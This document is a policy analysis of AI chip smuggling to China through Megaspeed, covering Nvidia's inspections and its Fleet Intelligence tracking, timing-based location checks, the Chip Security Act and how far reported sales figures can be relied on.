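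A rack of this kind has since turned up in a Shanghai data center. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built it, said on November 30, 2026 that it had used serial numbers to trace the rack to a Malaysian buyer that received it as a sample in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte said it had the necessary export permits and a signed agreement against resale to restricted destinations. Financing documents linked the rack to a Shanghai facility associated with Alice Huang, who had left Megaspeed in August 2025. The discovery refutes the argument about weight, but it does not show that Megaspeed smuggled anything, because Gigabyte did not name the Malaysian buyer.

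When The New York Times published its investigation in October 2025, an Nvidia spokesperson said Nvidia had confirmed that Megaspeed was headquartered in Singapore and had no Chinese shareholders, and had found no evidence that chips had gone to China. Checking shareholders is a weak test of a company that a Chinese firm had set up two years earlier. In November 2025, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

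Nvidia did not mention that it had stopped trusting Megaspeed. Huang testified in December 2026 that Nvidia had investigated shipments to Megaspeed, but that Megaspeed had blocked some of the inspections. Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes," he said, according to The Korea Times. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list.

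The date of the block matters because it determines what Nvidia knew when it reassured the public. The Commerce and Justice Departments give June 2025, as did Huang in the Senate. But *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, reports that Teter told House investigators he had ordered the block in October 2025. Perhaps Nvidia listed Megaspeed in June and enforced the ban fully only in October, but no witness is reported to have said so.

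If Nvidia cut Megaspeed off in June, it made both of its public statements afterward. If it did so in October, Huang's November interview still came later. He told senators that he learned of the listing "sometime later" and learned the details of Teter's decision only that week, so he may have believed what he told Bloomberg. But an official who relied on the interview would have been relying on a chief executive who may not have known that his own lawyer had banned the customer.

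Nvidia's conduct fits Grossman and Milgrom's argument about withheld evidence. Teter apparently treated the closed boxes as a bad sign and stopped selling. But the public heard only that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion, which an inspector can truthfully say after seeing only the boxes the customer chose to open.

### What a site visit can establish

An inspector does not need to open every box. At $40,000 per chip, $2 billion buys 50,000 chips, or 6,250 servers with eight chips each. Suppose the inspector takes the list of serial numbers from the seller, picks some at random and asks to see those servers. If a share *f* of all the servers is missing and the inspector asks for *n* of them, the chance of noticing at least one missing server is approximately:

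1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Share of servers missing | Chips missing | Chance of noticing with 60 servers | Chance of noticing with 300 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 500 | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 6% | 26% |

Two agents can check sixty servers if the servers are in one or two buildings. Even an agency as small as BIS can therefore detect large-scale smuggling fairly easily if it has the seller's list and the customer cooperates.

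This calculation fails if the customer refuses to show some of its servers. Suppose a customer shows 90% of them and says that all the missing ones are in the part it keeps closed. The inspector could examine all 5,625 servers on display and find nothing wrong. A careful inspector would therefore treat every server it asked for but could not see as missing until the customer produced it. Megaspeed's refusal to show some boxes should have weighed more heavily than any number of boxes Nvidia did see.

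The inspector also has to decide how many missing chips to tolerate. Teter indicated to the House investigators that in 2025 he might not have considered a failure to confirm the location of up to 50 Blackwell chips a sign of smuggling. That tolerance is defensible for a customer with 50,000 chips, because clerical errors could easily account for one chip in a thousand, but it is much harder to defend for a customer that bought 72. If a hundred customers each lost track of 50 chips, 5,000 would be unaccounted for, and a company that looked at each customer separately would see no problem.

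Sealed boxes are also hard to check. The label on a box carries a serial number, but the inspector has to open the box to be sure that the server is inside, and a customer may reasonably object to strangers handling equipment worth several hundred thousand dollars. Empty racks are hard to interpret because somebody may have removed the servers, or the servers may never have arrived. Indonesian police found empty racks in a raid on a Megaspeed subsidiary, according to a headline in HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*.

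Even a perfect count is correct only on the day of the visit. A customer who knows inspectors are coming can borrow servers or delay a shipment, and move everything the following week. Unannounced and repeat visits reduce this risk, but a seller usually needs the customer's permission to enter the building.

Nvidia had advantages over BIS as an inspector. It could look up the serial numbers, its engineers could tell if someone had tampered with a server, and it could threaten to stop supplying chips. But if it found smuggling, it stood to lose a $2 billion customer and face questions about its other customers in the region. To its credit, Nvidia eventually gave up the customer, but it would have helped officials more if it had also told them why.

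### Warnings that were not passed on

By the autumn of 2025, the government and Nvidia each had evidence that would have helped the other. Officials knew about the unopened boxes at Speedmatrix. Nvidia knew which chips it had sold and, if the June listing date is correct, that Megaspeed would not let it see all of them.

Nvidia says the government never warned it about Megaspeed. Jensen Huang also said he had never received a defensive intelligence briefing about Alice Huang, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). US agencies give such briefings to people whom foreign spies may be targeting. Some American officials suspect Alice Huang of ties to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies.

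The claim that Nvidia had no warning at all is hard to accept. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that American officials had passed on their concerns about Megaspeed to Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia. Huang testified that he had learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024." The Commerce Department's May 2025 request for information on all sales to one named customer was also a warning. Nvidia may still be right that nobody told it anything specific, since it could have known about the investigations without knowing that officials had seen unopened boxes.

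Information does not seem to have flowed well in the other direction either. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter learned in 2025 that Jensen Huang and other Nvidia executives had met with Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss Singapore's investigation. Teter also spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, and soon afterward he called Kessler, the head of BIS, about what he described as a "strange issue." Kessler referred him to the relevant enforcement officials. When Teter asked them about the Megaspeed investigation, they replied that it would be "highly unusual" to discuss an ongoing case. The committee's summary describes him asking for information but does not mention him telling the officials about the closed boxes.

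Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Commerce's investigators had to stop their work suddenly. TNW's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia stepped in, NYT reports* adds that the halt came after Teter had contacted the agents, though TNW had not verified this. In their joint statement, the Commerce and Justice Departments said only that Justice took the lead in a criminal investigation after the June check. Both accounts could be accurate, because an agency normally steps back when prosecutors take over a case. The order of events does not prove that the call caused the halt.

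The officials had a good reason to say little to Teter. Anything they told Nvidia could have reached Megaspeed, whose chief executive had met with Nvidia's leadership about an investigation. But BIS could have acted without revealing its evidence. It can send a seller an "is informed" letter, which requires a license for sales of certain goods or to certain customers without explaining what BIS knows. A letter about Megaspeed in late 2024 would have let BIS control each new shipment.

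Nvidia maintains that Commerce gave it permission to ship to Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. If so, Commerce was authorizing sales to a company it was also investigating. Commerce may have done this to avoid alerting the target, or for some other innocent reason. It's also possible that the licensing staff did not know what the investigators suspected, which is plausible given the outdated data systems that Senate staff found at BIS in 2024.

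### Sales after the ban

A seller's private ban does not stop other companies from selling to the banned customer. According to Tom's Hardware, The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after June 2025. The chips may have come directly from Nvidia or through other companies. Teter told the House investigators that Nvidia had also blocked Speedmatrix, but might not have told the server makers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia about the ban on Megaspeed. A server maker unaware of the ban would have had no reason to refuse an order.

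The government could have warned every seller at once by putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of organizations that cannot receive controlled American goods without a license. BIS did not add Megaspeed, its parent company and its subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand until November 23, 2026, about 17 months after the check in Singapore. The week before, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had written to the Commerce Department that it had delayed restrictions despite repeated national security warnings, MeriTalk reported. Listing Megaspeed in 2025 would have exposed the investigation, but Megaspeed already knew about it because agents had interviewed its chief executive.

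BIS also listed MSFusion, a company that has bought land for a data center in Malaysia. According to The Standard's *Megaspeed* (2026), corporate records show that MSFusion shares a director with Megaspeed, and a company secretary and registered address with Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. MSFusion's owner is a holding company in the Cayman Islands. MSFusion denies any "equity relationship" with Megaspeed, and sharing a director does not prove common ownership. But a seller's customer check should find this sort of connection. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Huang told senators that Nvidia was still investigating Megaspeed's affiliates, including some it had learned about from recent news reports.

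Malaysia is now asking Nvidia for help too. Its trade minister wants the company to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its know-your-customer records so that officials can prevent re-exports, The Rakyat Post reported. Nvidia's records would help, but the Shanghai rack passed through Gigabyte, so Malaysia would also need the server makers' customer lists.

### The testimony of December 2026

Jensen Huang answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours on December 1, in a closed session with leaders of two House committees. Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterward that Huang had acknowledged the diversion of some American AI chips to China, which he had previously denied. Meeks added that Huang did not specifically say the chips were Nvidia's.

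Huang went further in the Senate two days later, telling the Banking Committee's chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said the smuggling happened far down the supply chain, at "our customers' customers' customer," and that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a buyer it believed was diverting them. Asked about companies that rent computing power from Nvidia's customers, he said, "they're not my customers."

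This is a clear retreat from Huang's claim in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but it is not an admission about Megaspeed. He said in his prepared remarks to the House that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China," and he told senators that Nvidia had found no proof but was still investigating. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying about smuggling and about having counted every one of Megaspeed's chips (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang replied that his statements had been truthful. Whether they were depends partly on what he knew in 2025, but the closed boxes are a reason to doubt the count even if he believed it.

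A Justice Department official told Newsweek on the day of the Senate hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia was a witness in the department's smuggling investigations (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*). When Warren asked Huang whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling, he said, "Not that I recall" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*).

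The witnesses also disagreed about who at Nvidia was responsible for export compliance. Huang told the House committees that Teter ran it, along with customer checks and relations with government agencies. Teter, interviewed the next day, said he was not in charge. Meeks concluded that Nvidia "had no real person in charge," according to The Standard's *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Huang in interview, US lawmakers say* (2026). That may be too strong, since Nvidia has compliance staff and somebody ordered the inspections. But if Huang and Teter each thought the other was responsible, that would help explain why nobody told BIS about the closed boxes. Nvidia announced on November 30 that it would hire a chief compliance officer, who will report to Huang and the board, and that it would require customers to run software that tracks its chips.

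## Location checks run by the chipmaker

Nvidia announced its tracking requirement on November 30, 2026, the day before Jensen Huang faced questions in Congress about Megaspeed. Locating a chip remotely is hard because GPS signals are too weak to pass through a data center's walls, and a smuggler could fake them. Engineers have instead proposed timing how long the chip takes to respond to a message.

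### How a reply time limits distance

The method relies on the built-in secret key that recent AI chips already use for confidential computing. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The signature shows that this particular chip answered, and the random number prevents the operator from replaying an old answer. The landmark then uses the round-trip time to calculate how far away the chip can be:

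greatest possible distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the landmark sends its request, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds traveling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the landmark.

A fast reply proves that a chip is near, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away. As *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains, an operator can add delay but cannot make a signal arrive sooner than physics allows. Replies can also be slow when the operator is honest, because cables don't run in straight lines and the chip takes time to prepare its answer. Each millisecond of preparation adds 100 km to the estimated distance.

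Radio and laser links through the air carry signals at almost 300 km per millisecond, so the 200 km figure is not quite a physical limit. A cautious official would use the higher speed, and the 10-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 1,500 km. That is often good enough. China's Hainan island is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a landmark in Singapore that gets a valid reply within 10 milliseconds can rule out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. A landmark in Hanoi, about 150 km from the Chinese border, would need a reply within about 1 millisecond to rule out China. Several landmarks can narrow the area further, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

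A valid reply shows that a particular chip was in a particular region when it answered, but not who owns the chip, which customer is renting it or what job it is running. Chips in Malaysia rented to a Chinese company would pass every location check, so this method does not address the remote access that BIS restricted in November 2026.

Chips that are switched off also cannot respond to a location check. A check would have given officials no information about the boxes they saw in Malaysia in 2024 until someone unpacked the servers. A missing response is informative only if the operator must bring each chip online by a set date and explain any that fail to report.

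### Accuracy and ways to cheat

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports tests in which timing located an Nvidia B200 in a region with many landmarks to within 79 km. Timing located an older Nvidia V100 only to within 298 km, because the nearest reliable landmark was farther away. Either result would be precise enough to distinguish Singapore from China, but only the 79 km result could distinguish Hanoi from the Chinese side of the border.

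Timing checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Officials could not use such a check to tell whether a customer had moved its chips to another data center in the same city. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as highly feasible but relatively imprecise.

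Researchers have also demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Because the H100 was already in wide use, the demonstration suggests that officials would not have to wait for a new generation of chips.

A determined smuggler would try to fake the chip's identity rather than the timing of its replies. If the smuggler could extract the chip's secret key, a computer in Singapore could sign replies with it while the chip worked in Shanghai. Voltgrid News relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. Extracting a key should be difficult and expensive, so it probably makes little sense for a handful of chips. A state-backed buyer with thousands of chips has more reason to try, especially if it finds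 a flaw that exposes the keys of a whole chip model.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence began as an optional tool for managing data centers. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that could use a chip's confidential-computing features to indicate which country it was operating in. Customers could choose whether to install the software, and Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that smugglers could decline to do so.

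According to Nvidia's May 2026 post on the finished service, the operator of a data center installs a small program on each server. The program sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, where the operator can view them on a dashboard. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* divides the data into a description of each machine, collected once or whenever it changes, and performance readings, collected continually. According to Nvidia (2026), these readings include the chips' power draw, temperature, utilization and memory use, and the server's network traffic.

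The service also checks whether each chip is genuine and whether anyone has tampered with its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. As in confidential computing, the chip signs a set of measurements, which Nvidia's verification service then passes or fails. These checks run daily or on demand, but only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence monitors H100s and H200s, from the earlier Hopper generation, without this proof of identity. Hardware limits do not seem to fully explain the difference, since researchers have used an H100's built-in key for a location check.

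It is less clear how Fleet Intelligence determines location. Nvidia's May post covers inventory, health and integrity checks but does not describe a timing check. Fleet Intelligence groups servers by "compute zone," meaning a physical or cloud location, but Nvidia's installation instructions describe the zone as an optional label supplied by the operator. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the software Nvidia developed in 2025 used network delays to estimate where chips were. An auditor should find out whether a reported location comes from network delays or from a label, because a label is only the operator's own claim.

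### Who has to use it

Nvidia has extended the requirement in stages. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enroll to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to chips. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool so they could "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits," according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes the rule as covering only "some" overseas providers.

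Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia did not give a start date, list the chip models or say what would happen to operators that refused. The announcement does not mention hyperscalers or companies that buy chips for their own use. A shell company that buys servers and resells them is not a neocloud, so the rule would miss one of the most common smuggling methods unless Nvidia applied it to every buyer.

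Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server seller with a regional hub in Malaysia, said in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) that his company would promise to install the tracking software if that helped its customers get approval for chips. He was more worried that the new American export rules would slow sales to customers who had already passed screening. This suggests that honest buyers will accept tracking if it gets them chips sooner.

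Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-center chips. Nvidia published no total to compare this with, but Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate. They imply that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If Nvidia's share was the same 62.5% that Epoch AI estimated for shipments in spring 2026, its chips made up about 12.5 million of them.

| If the 100,000 tracked chips are all | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's stock at the end of 2025 |
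|---|---|---|
| H100s | 100,000 | 0.8% |
| B200s | 227,000 | 1.8% |

The real share in late 2026 is probably lower, because Nvidia has sold many more chips since. If computing products made up 80% of its $89 billion in data-center revenue in the quarter to July, and each chip cost $40,000 including its server, Nvidia sold about 1.8 million chips that quarter. The tracked chips would equal about five days of sales.

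The tracked chips are also not a representative sample of the rest. Early users included Lambda, an American neocloud with no obvious reason to avoid monitoring, while a buyer planning to smuggle chips had a strong reason not to enroll. Even if Nvidia found no enrolled chips in the wrong country, officials would learn almost nothing about the others. The most useful figure would be the share of chips sold to neoclouds outside the United States that are now enrolled, but Nvidia would need server makers' sales records as well as its own to calculate it.

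### From the chip to the auditor

Nvidia and the data center's operator make several decisions that shape what an official in Washington sees in a Fleet Intelligence report. For example, Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes a web dashboard where the operator chooses the period and the machines to include in an inventory report, then downloads it as a spreadsheet. The table traces the steps using Nvidia's technical documents and its November announcement.

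| Step | Who decides | What the official could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Enrollment | Nvidia chooses which customers must join, and the operator installs the program on its servers | Servers without the program, and chips still in boxes |
| Collection | Nvidia chooses which data the program collects | Who rents the chips |
| Location label | The operator can enter it | A false or outdated label |
| Proof of identity | Nvidia's verification service passes or fails each chip | H100s and H200s, which it does not test this way |
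| Storage | Nvidia keeps the data, but the operator can change how long | Records past the chosen period |
| Report | The operator selects the period and machines | Machines outside the selection |
| Audit | BIS asks, and the operator provides the report | Changes between audits |

Several of these choices have innocent purposes. A company that runs 20 data centers needs to filter its machines, and customers want to limit how long Nvidia keeps their data. But anyone can edit a downloaded spreadsheet, so BIS should compare the operator's copy with the data in Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia has not said whether it will give BIS data outside of audits. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software.

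BIS can make the tool much more useful by comparing its reports with sales records. Suppose a Malaysian neocloud bought 10,000 Blackwell chips and its report lists 9,200, all of which pass the identity check. The report alone doesn't show that any chips are missing. If Nvidia and the server makers give BIS the serial numbers of all 10,000, officials can see which 800 are unaccounted for. These may be spares, broken units or unopened deliveries, or they may have been smuggled to China. An inspector can then ask to see those 800 instead of picking servers at random.

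Nvidia says it will keep visiting customers' sites itself. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* cites a CNBC report that Nvidia is also asking neoclouds for assurances that they will not install the chips in restricted places or let restricted companies use them remotely. Site visits can catch chips that never went online. The assurances cover remote users, whom the software cannot identify, but depend on customers' honesty.

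### Checks run by a government or an independent body

Many proposals for location checks would have someone other than the chipmaker run them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an external regulator that would send challenges to chips from several landmarks, work out their locations from the delays in their replies, and act on the results. On its own, a check of this kind collects much less information than Fleet Intelligence, since it needs only the chip's identity and the reply times.

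The regulator would also learn directly when a chip stopped responding. Under Nvidia's arrangement, the chip may appear as a fault on the operator's dashboard, and BIS may not find out until the next audit.

Cost is not a serious obstacle. Transformer reported that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, estimated a worldwide network would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. The total, $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, is 2% to 10% of the $122 million that BIS had for enforcement when Kessler asked Congress for more. Using existing cloud servers as landmarks could reduce the cost. BIS would also need staff to investigate chips that failed the check, who would probably cost more than the servers.

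A government would still need the chipmaker to add the location check. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), chipmakers could do this with a firmware update and on-chip software that communicates with the landmarks. Only Nvidia can issue trusted firmware for its own chips, and it also creates the signing keys. After the update, though, officials could verify the signatures with Nvidia's public certificates instead of relying on its pass-or-fail service.

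The method in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reduces the dependence further by recognizing a chip from its physical characteristics instead of the manufacturer's key. It works on rented chips, so an inspector could in principle rent one like any other customer and test it. However, someone would first have to record the chip's characteristics, and the guarantees are weaker. An uncooperative operator could still add delay or refuse to respond.

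Foreign governments might dislike this arrangement more than Nvidia's, because a network of American government servers that regularly contacts computers in Malaysia or India looks like surveillance even if it measures only distance. An independent body could run the landmarks and give BIS only the serial numbers of chips that failed to respond or responded too slowly. Operators would then reveal less about themselves, and BIS would not have to rely on a seller to report problems with its customers.

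### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led a similar bill in the House. Foster wanted chips to contact a secure server that would estimate which country they were in. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that, according to two sources, Google's parent company, Alphabet, already did something similar with its own chips to protect them from theft.

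The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. That version had three main provisions, as summarized in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*:

- The Commerce Department must require location verification for advanced AI chips, to keep them out of unauthorized places.
- Chipmakers must report credible information about possible diversion.
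- The department must study further safeguards against misuse, theft and unauthorized transfers.

The bill leaves the method open, calling for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date it becomes law, as quoted in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Eastland describes the version lawmakers agreed on in December as requiring a mechanism for either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If the department accepted inventory monitoring, Nvidia might comply with something close to today's Fleet Intelligence, and the operator would still choose what to report. Officials will have to judge what is feasible, and Nvidia's engineers know more about that than anyone in the department.

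The reporting duty may help BIS more than the tracking. No such duty is known to have applied when Megaspeed kept Nvidia's inspectors away from some of its boxes. Under the Act, Nvidia would have to decide whether a blocked inspection counted as credible information about possible diversion. Commerce could settle the question by listing blocked inspections as an example.

The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The Senate had already included it in its version of the annual defense bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott became the last leader to approve including it in the final text, Eastland reported. Both chambers still had to pass the defense bill, as they have done every year for half a century, and the president had to sign it. The Trump administration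 had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers but, as of mid-November, had not endorsed them.

### The dispute over hidden access

In July 2025, trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility before Congress legislated. Eastland writes that an industry group that includes Nvidia also called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

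Supporters replied that most of the technology already existed. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation showed its processors already contained the necessary key. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy thought a rollout might take as little as six months and the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated two to four years. The original bill allowed 180 days, which is ambitious on either estimate. Nvidia has since promoted its own tracking software, which weakens the argument that tracking is infeasible, although tracking more than 100,000 chips whose owners volunteered is easier than tracking a million whose owners may want to cheat.

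Nvidia's public statement in August 2025 was more about control over chips than their location. The company rejected proposals for "kill switches," which would let somebody disable a chip remotely, and for "backdoors," hidden ways into it. It argued that hackers could find and use either one, according to the statement quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). This is a sound objection to a kill switch. Foster had suggested a form of one, with chips that would refuse to start without the proper export license. But the Chip Security Act did not include a kill switch, and a delay-based check needs neither a kill switch nor a backdoor.

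China also questioned the security of Nvidia's processors in 2025. A Chinese buyer cannot easily confirm what an American chip does, and a legal duty to add location checks would make hidden functions seem more plausible. Nvidia responded that its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors, and added in a December 2025 post that they contained no tracking hardware. The Fleet Intelligence monitoring program can read data but cannot change a server's settings, and Nvidia has published its source code, so customers can check what the program sends. They cannot check the chip's firmware in the same way, so the published code does less to address concerns about the chip.

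Some critics fear that tracking will drive foreign buyers to Huawei. Transformer noted in 2025 that Chinese chips remained far behind in quality and scale, so most buyers would have had to accept worse hardware to avoid a location check. Governments that want computing systems free of foreign control are more likely to switch, and the risk would grow if Chinese chips improved.

Customers have a more immediate reason to worry about the performance data. Fleet Intelligence collects power, temperature and memory readings like those Rahman and Tajdari used to distinguish training from other work. In principle, Nvidia could use them to learn which customers were training models and how busy their chips were. A customer that competes with Nvidia's cloud business, or with a company Nvidia has invested in, may not want to share this. Requiring only chip identity and reply times would address this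 concern without removing anything BIS needs for a location audit.

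## How accurate company figures on chips have been

Nvidia's tracking software covers only a small share of its chips, so officials and legislators still rely mostly on sales figures, announcements and researchers' estimates. Many of these numbers are correct but don't measure what their users assume they do.

### Nvidia's sales by country

Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 was $130.5 billion. Nvidia sorted revenue by billing address at the time, and on that basis Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion, or 18%, according to Voronoi (2025), a data-visualization site. This made Singapore look like Nvidia's second-largest market and an obvious place to search for smuggled chips.

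Nvidia said that customers used Singapore mainly for centralized invoicing, and that shipments to the country made up less than 2% of its revenue. That is under $2.6 billion, so at least $21 billion worth of products billed to Singapore went somewhere else. A Singaporean trade minister, Tan See Leng, gave a lower figure of less than 1%, according to TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA’s Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025). His figure independently supports Nvidia's if it came from Singapore's customs records, but not if he got it from Nvidia.

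In late 2025 Nvidia began sorting revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters, saying this gave a better picture. *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts for the year to January 2026, contains restated figures for earlier years. The table compares the two methods for the year to January 2025.

| Location | Revenue by billing address | Revenue by customer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|
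| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion | Included in "Other" |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
| China | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Other | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion |

Nvidia changed how it assigns sales to countries, which raised its reported sales to China for the same period by 46%, from $17.1 billion to $25 billion. Chinese companies must have had at least $7.9 billion of purchases billed to addresses outside China. This does not prove smuggling, because Nvidia's revenue includes gaming processors and slower AI chips that it could legally sell to them. But a legislator who used the earlier figure for Nvidia's sales to Chinese companies would have understated them by about a third.

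BIS also looks at headquarters in its remote-access rule, so the new method is closer to what export officials need. However, Nvidia appears to count its direct buyer, which is often a server maker. In the year to January 2026, Nvidia recorded $42.3 billion in sales to Taiwanese customers. It estimated that 76% of its data-center revenue from them came from end customers based in the United States and Europe, but did not say where the other 24% came from. That remainder could be as much as $10 billion, more than twice the total for "Other."

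Megaspeed is an example of how Nvidia's geographic sales categories can be unhelpful. Its direct purchases belong under "Other" because its headquarters are in Singapore. It also bought from Aivres, a Californian server maker with ties to China's Inspur, and Nvidia would probably have counted those chips as American sales.

Neither method shows where the chips are physically located. Notebookcheck put Malaysia's GPU imports, most of them from Nvidia, at about $5.3 billion in the three months to April 2025. That equals roughly 12% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter, but Nvidia's accounts don't list Malaysia separately under either method. Malaysia's customs statistics are a better guide to chips arriving there than anything in those accounts.

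### Announced and operating capacity

Politicians often quote the number or size of data centers that companies plan to build. Malaysia had approved 117 data-center projects by late 2026, but only 55 were operating, according to its trade minister in Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. These project counts do not show what share of the planned computing power exists. Malaysia also plans to charge operators for electricity capacity they reserve but do not use, which suggests officials think some have reserved too much.

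Researchers have to decide how to treat plans without dates. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data to chart planned AI clusters through 2030. They included undated plans for clusters smaller than about 100,000 H100s in the 2030 total, and left out China because they knew too little about its plans. Their chart summarizes the announcements reasonably well, but it would be a poor forecast if many of the projects stall.

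Export approvals are also easy to mistake for exports. According to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026), House Foreign Affairs Committee records show that American chipmakers received approval to sell Chinese buyers about 880,000 less advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Nvidia has since said that it stopped selling licensed H200s to China, so the number of chips that arrived may be much lower.

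The largest figure attached to Megaspeed, $13.3 billion in deals, has the same weakness. It comes from internal company records reported by Reuters and relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*. The records cover 110 transactions in 2024 and 2025, including loans and customer deposits, according to InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026). One entry is the return of a $2.12 billion deposit for 615 computing systems, and another is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems. Both amended an existing agreement with Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. Because the total adds a refund to an order, it does not give the value of any hardware. Reuters could not establish how many of the deals went ahead, according to Vedomosti's *Reuters* (2026).

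Trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, more than twice the $2 billion that The New York Times reported.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

Smugglers do not report their sales, so researchers extrapolate from the cases that come to light. The best-known estimate is in Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. It is that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

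Grunewald and Fist simulated two routes for smuggling AI chips into China many times, drawing each uncertain number at random from a plausible range. On one route, shell companies buy modest quantities from resellers in third countries. On the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, order large quantities from chipmakers or server makers, and send some of the chips to China. Most of the evidence came from news reports. As a rough check, Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. They warned that these data were patchy and probably unreliable.

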